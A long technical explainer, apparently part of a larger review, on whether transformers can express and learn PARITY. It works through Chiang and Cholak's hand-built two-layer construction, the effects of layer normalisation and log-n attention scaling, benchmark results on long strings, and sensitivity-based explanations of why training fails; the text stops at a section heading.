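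The vectors had 16 numbers and the hidden layer of the feed-forward network had 64. The transformer used layer normalisation with ε = 0.00001 and started from the PyTorch library's default random weights. It trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0003. It did not learn PARITY, and Chiang and Cholak report trying many other settings "to no avail".

The hand-built transformer needs vectors of 9 numbers without layer normalisation and 18 with it, because the version with layer normalisation stores every value together with its negative. A network with vectors of 16 numbers may therefore have been a little too small to hold that solution as written, which slightly weakens the experiment as a test of whether training can find it. The paper does not list the other settings, so it is unclear how many used larger vectors.

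The same researchers had no trouble training transformers on FIRST, the strings that begin with a 1, but the trained networks did poorly on much longer strings. A network trained on strings of 10 symbols was hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, and networks trained on longer strings did better but were still not perfect. On PARITY, training did not find a solution in the first place.

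### A benchmark for longer strings, 2022 and 2023

The largest study of longer strings was DeepMind's *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022), which trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, including parity. Each training step used 128 strings, randomly generated at that step, with lengths between 1 and 40. Training lasted a million steps, so a network saw up to 128 million strings. The test strings had between 41 and 500 symbols.

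Their transformer had five layers and vectors of 64 numbers. It used full attention and read the whole string, plus one empty symbol at the end where it gave its answer. Unlike the networks of 2020, it was trained to produce only this one answer, without running parities as targets, so its score is an ordinary accuracy and guessing gives 50 per cent. They wanted to know whether a type of network could learn the task at all, so they trained every network from ten random starting points with three learning rates and reported the best result.

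| Network | Best run, lengths 41 to 500 | Mean over starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 95.5% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | 52.0% | 50.4% |

The recurrent networks had learned something very close to the two-state automaton. When Delétang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a simple recurrent network on this task, the states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last symbol read.

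The transformer's best result was 1.6 points above its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across initializations. The transformer failed to extend to longer sequences, though it probably fit the training lengths. Delétang and colleagues report that a million steps were enough for near-optimal performance at the training lengths on all tasks and with all types of network, but this describes the whole study rather than parity in particular.

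They also tested whether more layers or more data would help. With relative positional encodings, a five-layer transformer scored 50.3 per cent after 100,000 steps, 51.5 per cent after a million and 52.0 per cent after ten million. Networks with 10, 15, 20 and 25 layers never scored above 50.5 per cent, however long they trained. Transformers did much better on another task in the benchmark, telling whether the first and last symbols of a string are the same, where the best one scored 96.4 per cent.

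In the task that Delétang and colleagues call cycle navigation, a closer relative of parity, the input is a list of steps forwards, backwards or in place on a ring of five positions, and the network has to give the final position. As with parity, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, but the count is needed modulo 5 instead of modulo 2. The best transformer reached 61.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its first-layer attention weights were spread evenly over the string or over all symbols of one kind, so it was averaging, as in the k/n scheme for parity. At length 20 its final vectors formed five separate groups, one for each answer, but on longer strings the groups moved closer together and eventually mixed.

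In their main results, Delétang and colleagues reported a score only for the best positional encoding on each task, though they plotted accuracy curves for all five encodings they tried. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reported a score for every encoding at the same training and test lengths. The team also proposed a remedy for the fact that positions 41 to 500 have encodings that do not occur in training. For a training string of 30 symbols, for example, they drew 30 different random numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them and used them as the positions. This trained the network on large positions using only short strings.

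| Positional encoding | How it marks position | PARITY, standard | PARITY, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not at all | 51.9% | – |
| Sine and cosine | adds waves of different lengths | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Learned | adds a trained vector for each position | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| Relative | adjusts scores by the distance between two positions | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| ALiBi | lowers scores in proportion to distance | 51.7% | 50.3% |
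| RoPE | rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position | 51.3% | 52.3% |

Every figure is again the best of 30 runs, so differences of one or two points between encodings probably mean nothing. The randomised encodings raised accuracy by an average of 12 points across the 15 tasks and took some from near chance to 100 per cent, but accuracy on parity did not improve.

Unfamiliar positions therefore cannot fully explain why transformers fail on longer parity strings, because the network without positional encoding received no unfamiliar ones and also scored 51.9 per cent. The 2020 proof does not explain that score either, because the empty symbol at the end of each string works like a start marker and makes it possible for the network to compute the string's length.

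### Fitting parity in a single pass, 2026

More recent experiments have made progress on fitting the training lengths, but only with extra help during training. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with four layers, eight heads, vectors of 512 numbers and causal attention, which are much larger than the networks of 2020 and 2022. Each network was trained on random strings of one length between 8 and 256 and tested on new random strings of the same length. They compared two kinds of training for a network that answers in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

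When the final answer was the only target, the networks reached 66 per cent accuracy on 8-bit strings and 50 per cent on longer ones. Only 256 different 8-bit strings exist, and training ran for 6,000 steps with 256 strings each, so the network was trained on each one about 6,000 times and still had not memorised the answers.

When the running parity was a target at every position, 15 of 18 networks reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, and the other three stayed at 50 per cent. Unlike the steps in a scratchpad, these intermediate values are never input to the network and affect only the training loss. The target is the first bit at the first position, the parity of the first two bits at the second, and so on, so every training string also contains all the shorter parity problems.

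The next-symbol task of 2020 used the same kind of target, with much weaker results. The 2020 networks had vectors of at most 32 numbers and trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 strings, while those of He and colleagues trained on more than 1.5 million random strings. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which change mattered.

The transformers in the DeepMind study also received only final answers, yet by the study's general statement they fitted strings of up to 40 symbols. Two differences in training may explain why they succeeded where those of He and colleagues failed. The DeepMind networks trained for a million steps instead of a few thousand. They also trained on all lengths from 1 to 40 together, so they too had short strings to start from, whereas He and colleagues trained on one length at a time.

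A second experiment by He and colleagues contains parity in disguise. The network receives a list of reorderings of five objects and has to work out the result of applying them one after another. Every reordering is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the combined result is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd ones. With a target at every position, most networks learned whether the result was even or odd:

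| Length of the list | Networks that learned even or odd |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 of 3 |
| 32 | 6 of 8 |
| 64 | 5 of 8 |
| 128 | 8 of 8 |
| 256 | 0 of 3 |

A network trained only on the final answer, "even" or "odd", had an accuracy of 48 to 50 per cent on inputs of length 16 to 64. After 120,000 training steps, accuracy was still between 46 and 51 per cent.

He and colleagues tested each network at its training length, so these results don't show that the networks' solutions work at other lengths. Ordinary transformers can now fit parity at a given length without writing out intermediate steps, although not reliably. The DeepMind figures remain the best measure of performance beyond the training lengths.

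Other recent successes change the training data or the network. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers learned the parity of 11 or 12 bits after training long enough on a mixture of short solutions and long ones with the steps written out. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer network can learn the parity of a hidden subset of the bits with written steps, and can give the answer directly after training gradually removes those steps. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses no intermediate targets, but its network applies the same layer once for each input bit, so its depth grows with the length of the input.

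Large language models do not pick up single-pass parity from their general training either, at least in the one family that He and colleagues tested. They described parity as a coin that is flipped or left alone at each step, and gave the problem to four models from the open-weight Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced every token of each model's written reasoning with a neutral symbol and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was between 44 and 56 per cent at every length, including strings of four steps. The three smaller models had identical scores at each length, as they would if they all gave the same answer every time. Qwen3 models normally reason in writing before they answer, so these scores show how they perform without that text, not how well they could perform if trained to answer directly.

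## A two-layer transformer that recognises parity, 2022

While training kept failing, Chiang and Cholak wrote the weights of a parity transformer by hand. It has two layers with two heads each, represents tokens as vectors of 9 numbers, and uses the same weights for every input length. Only 20 of the weights outside the token embeddings are nonzero.

### From hidden units to positions

They started from the 1986 feed-forward network that has one hidden unit for each possible count of 1s. Gradient descent had found that network unaided. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) trained small networks on parity problems of two to eight bits in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a report that preceded the 1986 book chapter. One four-bit network reached a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible strings. Its hidden units counted the 0s instead of the 1s,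 which works equally well when the length is fixed. The training data contained every possible string, so the experiment did not test the network on new ones.

According to Rumelhart and colleagues, a network of this kind needs at least n hidden units for n bits. A fixed-size transformer cannot add hidden units, but it applies the same feed-forward network at every position, so a string of 1,000 symbols gets 1,000 copies without extra weights. Chiang and Cholak used position i to compute the value of hidden unit i.

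Each copy of the ReLU network then only has to test whether k equals its own position number, so no single copy has to separate all the odd counts from the even ones.

| Step | Network of 1986 | Transformer of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 1s | a sum, k | an average, k/n |
| Compare the count with each whole number | n hidden units | n positions, with three hidden units each |
| Separate odd from even | output weights +1 and −1 | one head favours odd positions, the other even ones |
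| Distance from the threshold | ½ at every length | about 2/n² at best |

### The construction

The network puts an extra token, CLS (for "classification"), in front of the string and gives its answer at that position. Chiang and Cholak count CLS in n, as does the rest of this section, so a string of five bits has n = 6. CLS is at position 0 and the bits are at positions 1 to n − 1.

Each of the nine entries in a vector has one purpose. The input fills the first five, and the layers fill the others.

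| Entry | Content at position i | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the symbol is 0, otherwise 0 | token embedding |
| 2 | 1 if the symbol is 1, otherwise 0 | token embedding |
| 3 | 1 if the symbol is CLS, otherwise 0 | token embedding |
| 4 | i/n | positional encoding |
| 5 | cos iπ, which is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones | positional encoding |
| 6 | k/n | attention, layer 1 |
| 7 | 1/n | attention, layer 1 |
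| 8 | 1/n if i = k, otherwise 0 | feed-forward network, layer 1 |
| 9 | the output s (at CLS) | attention, layer 2 |

**Counting.** One head in layer 1 has all-zero query and key matrices, so all its scores are 0 and every position gets weight 1/n. The head therefore averages entries 2 and 3 over the whole string. The average of entry 2 is k/n. Entry 3 equals 1 at exactly one position, so its average is 1/n. (Strobl and colleagues point out that the guarantee of exactly one CLS token can be useful in constructions, as it is here.) The other head in this layer does nothing.

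**Marking position k.** The feed-forward network at position i now has i/n, k/n and 1/n, and uses three hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, k/n − i/n − 1/n)

h₂ = max(0, k/n − i/n)

h₃ = max(0, k/n − i/n + 1/n)

It writes m = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ into entry 8. At positions after k, all three units are 0, so m = 0. At positions before k, their values are evenly spaced, so h₁ + h₃ = 2h₂ and m is again 0. At position k, the values are 0, 0 and 1/n, so m = 1/n. Therefore m is nonzero only at position k, and k is the number of 1s in the string. If the string contains no 1s, the nonzero value is at position 0, which holds CLS.

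The network needs the entry 1/n to build a spike one position wide. Neighbouring values of i/n are 1/n apart, and no constant in the weights could equal that spacing at every length.

The 1986 network tests whether k is at least j, while the transformer tests whether k equals j. Chiang and Cholak give two reasons for the change. The first is that transformers use ReLU units instead of step functions. The second is that attention weights have to sum to 1, so when n is odd, the odd and even positions receive different weights, and subtracting one group from the other doesn't work as it does in the 1986 network.

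**Testing whether k is odd.** In layer 2, the CLS position reads entry 8 with two heads. The odd head gives a score of c to every odd position and −c to every even position, where c is any positive constant. The even head does the opposite, and its result enters with a minus sign. Only position k has a non-zero value to contribute, so

s = (weight of k in the odd head − weight of k in the even head) / n

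When n is even, each head favours exactly half of the positions. Its weights are eᶜ/Z for a favoured position and e⁻ᶜ/Z for any other, with Z = (n/2)(eᶜ + e⁻ᶜ). Substituting these gives

s = 2 tanh(c)/n² if k is odd, and s = −2 tanh(c)/n² if k is even.

The layer's feed-forward network does nothing, and a sigmoid turns s into a probability that exceeds one half exactly when k is odd.

### 10110 by hand

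With CLS in front, 10110 has n = 6 and k = 3. Layer 1 writes 3/6 and 1/6 into entries 6 and 7 at every position. The table shows the values the three hidden units compute next, multiplied by 6 to avoid fractions.

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | CLS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6h₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h₃ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
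| 6m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mark, 1/6, is at position 3. It doesn't matter that the symbol there is a 1. The string 11010 also contains three 1s, and its mark would also be at position 3, where the symbol is a 0.

Let c = 1. Each head favours three positions, so Z = 3 × (2.718 + 0.368) = 9.258. A favoured position gets a weight of 0.294 and any other position 0.040. Position 3 is odd, so the odd head returns 0.294/6 = 0.0489 and the even head returns −0.040/6 = −0.0066. They add up to

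s = 0.0423,

which is 2 tanh(1)/36. The probability of "yes" is 0.511, so the network accepts the string, correctly but with a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits.

Flipping the third bit gives 10010. The count falls to 2, layer 1 writes 2/6 instead of 3/6, and the mark moves one place to the left, to position 2. This position is even, so the odd head gives it the small weight and the even head gives it the large one. The heads return 0.0066 and −0.0489, s is −0.0423 and the probability is 0.489, so the network correctly rejects the string. Any other single flip also moves the mark by one place, from an odd position to an even one or the reverse.

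### A thousand positions, and odd lengths

At n = 1,000, the string has 999 bits and the mark has a height of 0.001. Each head spreads its attention over 1,000 positions, so a favoured position gets a weight of 0.00176 and any other gets 0.00024. The output is the difference between these weights times 0.001, or about 0.0000015 in size, so the probability of "yes" for a string in the language is 0.5000004.

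A larger c hardly helps, because tanh(c) never exceeds 1 and the output therefore cannot be larger than 2/n². Two effects cause the factor 1/n². The ReLU network has fixed weights, so the mark cannot be much higher than the 1/n gap between neighbouring positions. The mark could also be at any of n/2 positions, so the second layer has to spread its attention over all of them, and this shrinks the output by another factor of n.

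When n is odd, there is one more even position than odd positions (CLS counts as even), and the two heads no longer have the same denominator. The odd head has

Z₁ = ((n − 1)/2)eᶜ + ((n + 1)/2)e⁻ᶜ

and the even head has

Z₂ = ((n + 1)/2)eᶜ + ((n − 1)/2)e⁻ᶜ.

The output becomes

s = (n + 1) sinh(2c) / (nZ₁Z₂) if k is odd, and s = −(n − 1) sinh(2c) / (nZ₁Z₂) if k is even.

In their appendix, Chiang and Cholak print cosh instead of sinh in the odd case, but their own subtraction, e²ᶜ − e⁻²ᶜ, gives sinh. Both functions are positive for positive c, so the slip does not affect the sign. A string of six bits has n = 7, and with c = 1 the output is correctly positive (0.036) for an odd number of 1s and negative (−0.027) for an even number.

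Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction by modifying PyTorch's standard transformer code and tested it on strings of random lengths between 1 and 1,000, where it made no mistakes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of a correct "yes" rounds to exactly one half once n passes about 3,600, although the sign of s could still be right.

### How this squares with the 1/n lemma

Hahn's lemma, which limits the effect of a single symbol to a constant divided by n, applies to this transformer because its weights are the same for all n, its positional entries stay between −1 and 1, and its ReLU networks are Lipschitz-continuous. Flipping one bit switches the output between 2 tanh(c)/n² and −2 tanh(c)/n². For large n, this change of 4 tanh(c)/n² is far smaller than the lemma allows.

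The construction is therefore consistent with the lemma and still classifies every string correctly. Chiang and Cholak tested it on 1,000 random strings at each length, and its cross-entropy rose quickly towards 1 bit as the strings got longer, as Hahn predicted.

### Restoring confidence with layer normalisation

The version described so far has no layer normalisation, which the original transformer applies after every residual connection. Normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector, and this would damage the construction by mixing k/n with eight unrelated numbers. Chiang and Cholak therefore store every value together with its negative, doubling the vectors to 18 numbers. For example, (0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.1, −0.5, −0.1). The mean is then always 0, so subtracting it changes nothing.

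Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless. The feed-forward networks have no constant terms, so multiplying their input by a positive factor multiplies their output by the same factor. In layer 2, rescaling only changes the effective value of c, which can be any positive number.

Normalisation can also restore the lost confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a third layer that erases everything except the output and its negative, leaving the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). With d entries, its variance is 2s²/d. If ε = 0, normalisation divides s by √(2s²/d), which gives √(d/2) with the same sign as s. For d = 18 this is 3 or −3, however small s was. Multiplying by a constant then gives any desired confidence at every length. With d = 18, a factor of 1.66 keeps the cross-entropy at 0.01 bits. The same extra layer works for any transformer that uses layer normalisation with ε = 0 and recognises a language.

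When s crosses zero, the output jumps from −3 to 3, so two strings with arbitrarily close values of s can have outputs that differ by 6. Because of this jump, Hahn's lemma does not apply to the network.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a manual of such constructions that Chiang co-wrote, compares several ways to store a true-or-false value. If "false" is (−1, 1) and "true" is (1, −1), both have the same mean and variance. If the pair is instead (−δ, δ) or (δ, −δ) with variable δ, the mean stays fixed but the variance changes with δ, which allows normalisation to amplify the pair.

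With ε > 0 the divisor is √(2s²/d + ε), which can never be smaller than √ε. Taking the logits s computed above for c = 1 and applying only the final normalisation (the earlier ones would rescale s somewhat), we get:

| n | s without normalisation | After normalisation, ε = 0 | After normalisation, ε = 0.00001 | Cross-entropy, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.042 | 3 | 2.93 | 0.08 bits |
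| 100 | 0.00015 | 3 | 0.048 | 0.97 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 3 | 0.00048 | 0.9997 bits |

The usual small ε makes almost no difference for very short strings. By n = 100, it dominates the divisor, so normalisation multiplies s by only about 316, while s shrinks like 1/n². In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the cross-entropy with ε > 0 was lower than without normalisation but still grew towards 1 bit as n increased. With ε = 0, it was the same at every length.

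Implementations use a positive ε, so the lemma applies to transformers in practice. Chiang and Cholak conclude that low cross-entropy is probably not a very useful measure of what a type of network can express, because it can depend on such a small detail.

### FIRST, and attention that thins out

The hand-built transformer for PARITY with ε = 0 has a cross-entropy close to 0, but training never found it, and small changes to one of its weights are enough to break it. Training does succeed on FIRST, but the trained transformers have trouble generalising from short strings to long ones.

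The exact transformer that Chiang and Cholak built for FIRST gives position 1 a score of c and relies on a value of exactly 0 at every other position. Training is unlikely to produce such a solution. It starts from random embeddings that fill every entry, and residual connections carry them into every layer, so the values at the other positions will rarely be exactly 0.

To see what may happen instead, they analysed a one-layer network without these exact zeros. Every 1 has the value ½, and every 0 has the value −½, as does CLS. The output is

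s = ((eᶜ − 1)(x₁ − ½) + k − n/2) / (eᶜ + n − 1)

where x₁ is the first bit. The first term in the numerator carries the right answer. The rest, k − n/2, depends on how many 1s there are in the whole string and can push the result the wrong way. The network is right on every string if eᶜ > n − 1, that is, if c > log(n − 1).

Suppose that training on strings of 10 bits, where n = 11, has made eᶜ equal to 12, which is enough to classify all such strings correctly. On random strings of 1,000 bits, the first bit contributes 5.5 or −5.5, while k − n/2 has a standard deviation of about 16, so the network would be right only about 65 per cent of the time. A network trained on longer strings has to learn a larger c, which extends the range of lengths it can handle, but no fixed c works at all lengths.

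The trained networks behaved in much the same way. Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and measured how much attention the first position received on 1,000-symbol test strings. The first position received a smaller share of attention when the training strings were shorter.

They fix this by multiplying every attention score by log n before the softmax. A score of c then produces exp(c log n) = nᶜ instead of eᶜ, so the preferred position's weight keeps pace with the growing number of competing positions. With c = 1, the first position in the exact construction gets the weight n/(2n − 1), which is just over one half at every length. The output always lies between ¼ and ½ in size, so a constant multiplier can make it as confident as desired. The same scaling also makes the network without exact zeros correct on every string, although its margin on the string 1000…0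 still shrinks like 1/n.

Hahn's lemma does not cover this network either, because the lemma assumes that the scores stay below a fixed limit. If the scores grow like log n, the lemma's bound need not shrink as n grows.

With log n scaling, the trained networks reached perfect accuracy and cross-entropy on FIRST strings of length 1,000, whichever length they had trained on. Chiang and Cholak also tested the scaling on English-to-Vietnamese translation, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. When the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, the scaling made no significant difference (32.5 against 32.6). When they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised the score from 11.4 to 12.4.

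Nakanishi (2025) arrived at the same factor in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* by measuring a language model with 162 million parameters. The model had a separate trainable multiplier for each context size up to 1,024 tokens, and after training these multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models with log n scaling could retrieve a seven-digit number from contexts about ten times longer than those in training, where the standard softmax failed. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) also multiplies attention scores by a logarithm of the position. In its experiments, a model extended less well to longer inputs with a constant multiplier, and worse still with none.

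Log n scaling barely helps the parity construction. It turns tanh(c) into tanh(c log n), so at n = 1,000 the output rises from 0.0000015 to 0.0000020. Scaling helps when a head has to attend to one position among many, but the heads in layer 2 have to keep attending to half of the string.

Chiang and Cholak use these cases to separate the questions of existence, confidence and training:

| Language and network | Some weights are right on every string | They can stay confident at every length | Training finds a solution |
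|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY, normalisation with ε > 0 | yes | no | no |
| PARITY, normalisation with ε = 0 | yes | yes | no |
| FIRST, standard attention, ε > 0 | yes | no | for short strings only |
| FIRST, scores multiplied by log n | yes | yes | yes, tested up to length 1,000 |

### The encoding that changes with the length

The parity construction uses two unusual positional entries, cos iπ and i/n. Chiang and Cholak defend cos iπ as fairly standard because the original transformer also used cosine waves, though with longer periods. They call i/n "admittedly not standard" but reasonable and extremely easy to compute.

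The construction cannot replace i/n with i, because attention gives the count only as the fraction k/n, and the position must also be a fraction of n for the two to be compared. A network given i and 1/n would have to multiply them, and a ReLU network of fixed size cannot multiply two varying numbers exactly at all lengths because it is piecewise linear. The *Cookbook* by Yang and colleagues gives a method for multiplication, but it is approximate and uses a different activation function.

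Yang and colleagues allow positional encodings to depend on n, on the grounds that they are not parameters, but ask that constructions state how hard the encodings are to compute. Computing i/n takes a single division. Kozachinskiy and colleagues, however, count the dependence on n among the impractical assumptions of earlier parity transformers.

Causal attention would break the construction in two ways. Position i could not know n, and it could average only the symbols up to i, whereas every position needs the total count, as k/n, to decide whether it carries the mark. Moving CLS to the end of the string would not solve the second problem, because earlier positions would still lack the total. In 2025, Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed n from the positional encoding by adding a third layer, but their transformer still needs full attention.

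## Why training misses the solution: sensitivity and sharp minima, 2022 to 2025

Chiang and Cholak proved that transformer weights that compute PARITY exist, but training did not find them. One obstacle affects every kind of network, and a second, which Hahn and Rofin explained in 2024, is specific to transformers.

### No credit for partial solutions

A network that has solved most of a parity problem scores no better than one that has solved none of it. The table compares PARITY on three bits with two rules that ignore the third bit.

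| String | PARITY | Rule A: is the first bit 1? | Rule B: do the first two bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 001 | yes | no | no |
| 010 | yes | no | yes |
| 011 | no | no | yes |
| 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | no | yes | yes |
| 110 | no | yes | no |
| 111 | yes | yes | no |

Rule B computes the parity of the first two bits and is missing only the third. Yet both rules are right on four of the eight strings. The strings form pairs, such as 000 and 001, that differ only in the third bit. A function that ignores this bit gives both strings in a pair the same answer, but PARITY gives them opposite answers, so the function is right on exactly one of them.

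The same argument works at any length. A network that tracks 29 of 30 bits perfectly still gets the parity right only half of the time, and its cross-entropy cannot fall below 1 bit, the same as guessing. For the majority of 101 bits, however, the first bit alone matches the answer 54 per cent of the time, and any 100 of the bits predict it 96 per cent of the time. Training on majority can therefore improve a little with each bit that the network takes into account.

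The gradient shows the same difference. Write yes and no as 1 and −1, let f(x) be the right answer and T(x) the network's output, and take the squared error (T(x) − f(x))². If T′(x) is the rate at which the output on x changes with some weight, the average loss changes with that weight at the rate

2 · average of T(x)T′(x) − 2 · average of f(x)T′(x)

Only the second term depends on the right answers. It is the correlation between PARITY and the weight's effect on the output. If that effect does not depend on every input bit, the correlation is exactly zero, and the gradient for this weight contains no information about the task.

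### Hidden subsets and fixed positions

An older hardness result in learning theory covers a related problem, in which the learner must learn the parity of an unknown subset of the n bits. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that is wrong about one bit is no more accurate than one that is wrong about all of them.

The result concerns learners that use statistical queries. These learners receive only averages over the data, such as how often the third bit matches the label, rather than individual examples, and each average has a small error. Gradient descent works in much the same way, because each step uses a gradient averaged over many examples.

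For any query whose values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation above 0.01 with it. If the averages are accurate to 0.01, an uninformative reply therefore rules out at most 10,000 candidates. With 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion subsets, so the learner may need 100,000 queries. With 100 bits it may need 10²⁶. The examples contain enough information to find the subset, since a learner that can look at them one by one needs only slightly more than n of them to find it by solving linear equations. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) reports that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps.

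This explanation does not cover PARITY itself, where the subset is always the whole string and the learner has nothing to search for. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) makes this point and adds that gradient descent can learn the full parity from suitable starting weights. For example, if every first-layer weight of a feed-forward network starts at 1, the network computes the count of 1s before any training. The paper also proves that gradient descent with limited numerical precision fails on high-degree parities when a two-layer ReLU network starts from random Gaussian weights and is trained with a correlation loss.

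The type of network also matters. Recurrent networks learn PARITY easily from ordinary random starting weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* shows that the loss has no minimum-norm spurious local minima for a tree-shaped network that combines the bits in pairs. At a spurious local minimum, every small change to the weights increases the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere.

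Transformers can learn sparse parity, the parity of a few fixed positions in a long string. Hahn and Rofin cite 2022 experiments by Edelman and colleagues that found this. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer causal transformers on up to 65,536 examples, with inputs of 8 to 256 symbols. The networks learned sparse parity, but on full PARITY they did not fit even their training data.

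Partial solutions to sparse parities also do no better than chance. A network that reads only two of three relevant bits is still guessing. But there are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so the search is much shorter.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, proved that k trainable heads are enough to learn the parity of k unknown positions (here k is the number of relevant positions, not the count of 1s). Their transformer has a single attention layer, and its positional encoding places the n positions around a circle. Each head has two trainable numbers that set a direction on that circle, and it attends most to the position nearest that direction. The feed-forward network after the heads is frozen, with weights that compute parity from the number of 1s among k positions, so training only has to rotate the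 k heads until they point at the relevant positions.

The number of trainable weights does not depend on n, whereas a feed-forward network needs at least on the order of n weights for the same task. The theorem does not guarantee fast training. For a given n, each step reduces the loss by a constant factor, but the proved factor approaches 1 as n grows because it contains a term proportional to 1/2ⁿ. The proof also makes the attention almost hard by dividing the scores by a temperature that shrinks like 1/n. Full PARITY would need n such heads, so the network would have to grow with the input length.

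### Moving one weight

To show why training would miss the solution in their hand-built transformer, Chiang and Cholak varied one weight and held the others fixed. They used the version with layer normalisation and ε = 0. The weight belongs to the head that computes k/n, and its correct value is 1, which gives 100 per cent accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0. On either side of 1, the cross-entropy oscillates so rapidly that they think gradient descent would have difficulty returning to the solution even after a small disturbance.

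The oscillation follows from the construction. With weight w, layer 1 writes wk/n instead of k/n, so the feed-forward network puts its mark at position wk instead of position k. If wk is not a whole number, the mark splits between the two neighbouring positions and the nearer one gets the larger share. The network then reports the parity of wk rounded to the nearest whole number. In a random string of 1,000 bits, k almost always lies between 450 and 550, which gives the following results (ignoring small distortions from layer normalisation):

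| Weight w | Distance the mark moves | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | all right |
| 1.002 | 0.9 to 1.1 positions | almost all wrong |
| 1.004 | 1.8 to 2.2 positions | almost all right |
| 1.006 | 2.7 to 3.3 positions | almost all wrong |

At about w = 1.06, the distance varies so much from string to string that the network is right about half the time, and changing w further makes little difference. The range of weights around 1 that gives the right answers is only about 0.002 wide, and it narrows in proportion to 1/n. If training reaches w = 1.3, for example, the loss doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower w.

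*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this observation, arguing that functions that depend on larger groups of bits at once require a feed-forward network with higher curvature, which makes the second derivatives of the loss larger. But the plot concerns only one weight in one construction, and a different set of weights for PARITY might have been less fragile.

### What high sensitivity requires

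Hahn and Rofin proved that any transformer that answers PARITY confidently on long strings is fragile. They start from the idea behind Hahn's 1/n lemma, that a single bit has little influence on an average. For one flipped bit to reverse a confident answer, the network has to amplify that influence, which it can do with large weights or layer normalisation.

To measure the effect of normalisation on a string x, they take the largest value of 1 + 1/√(variance + ε) over all positions in a layer and multiply these values over the layers. They call the product the blowup, B(x). For a transformer with H heads per layer whose output has average sensitivity a, they prove

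C · average of B(x)² ≥ a/√(n log n) − H/n

The constant C grows exponentially with the size of the query and key matrices in every layer after the first, and polynomially with the other weights. A sensitive transformer must therefore have large weights, a large blowup, or both.

For PARITY with outputs of 1 and −1, a equals n, and the right-hand side is close to √(n/log n), which is 4.7 for 100 bits, 33 for 10,000 and 269 for a million. If the weights stay the same, the blowup must keep growing with n. This is impossible with ε > 0, because the blowup never exceeds (1 + 1/√ε) to the power of the number of layers. For FIRST and majority, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the inequality doesn't require a large blowup on average. Majority does need a large blowup on the rare strings with almost equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

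In the new part of the proof, Hahn and Rofin show that, for all but a tiny fraction of strings, the first attention layer avoids the exponential factor that makes Hahn's lemma weak for networks with large scores. Suppose a head prefers 1s, and rank the positions by the score they would get if they held a 1. In almost every string, at least a quarter of the positions ranked above the qth hold a 1, unless q is small. The qth-ranked position then has at most about 4/q of the total weight, however large the scores are, and the sum of 4/q over all positions is about 4 log n. Flipping each bit in turn therefore changes the attention weights by a total of order log n.

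The exceptions are strings such as 000…0. If a head attends strongly to 1s, any flip in such a string shifts most of its attention to the flipped position, and the total change over all n flips is of order n. These strings are so rare that they hardly affect an average over all strings.

The inequality also separates functions that are equally easy to write down. Each 1 in a string has a running share, the fraction of all the 1s that have appeared by that point. The number of 1s is odd exactly when more than half of these shares exceed one half. In 10110, the shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3. Two of the three exceed one half, so the count is odd. With four 1s, the shares are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4. Only two of the four exceed one half, so the count is even. PARITY is therefore a majority vote over majority votes. Transformers learn majority well, but nesting one majority inside another multiplies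 two sensitivities of order √n, which gives PARITY its sensitivity of n.

The large constant C limits what the inequality implies for real networks. By the paper's definition, C exceeds 100,000 for a network of the size that Hahn and Rofin trained (two heads, vectors of 128 numbers), even if no weight matrix has a norm above 1. The blowup is always at least 1, so the inequality adds no constraint until strings are hundreds of billions of bits long.

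### Tiny random changes to all the weights

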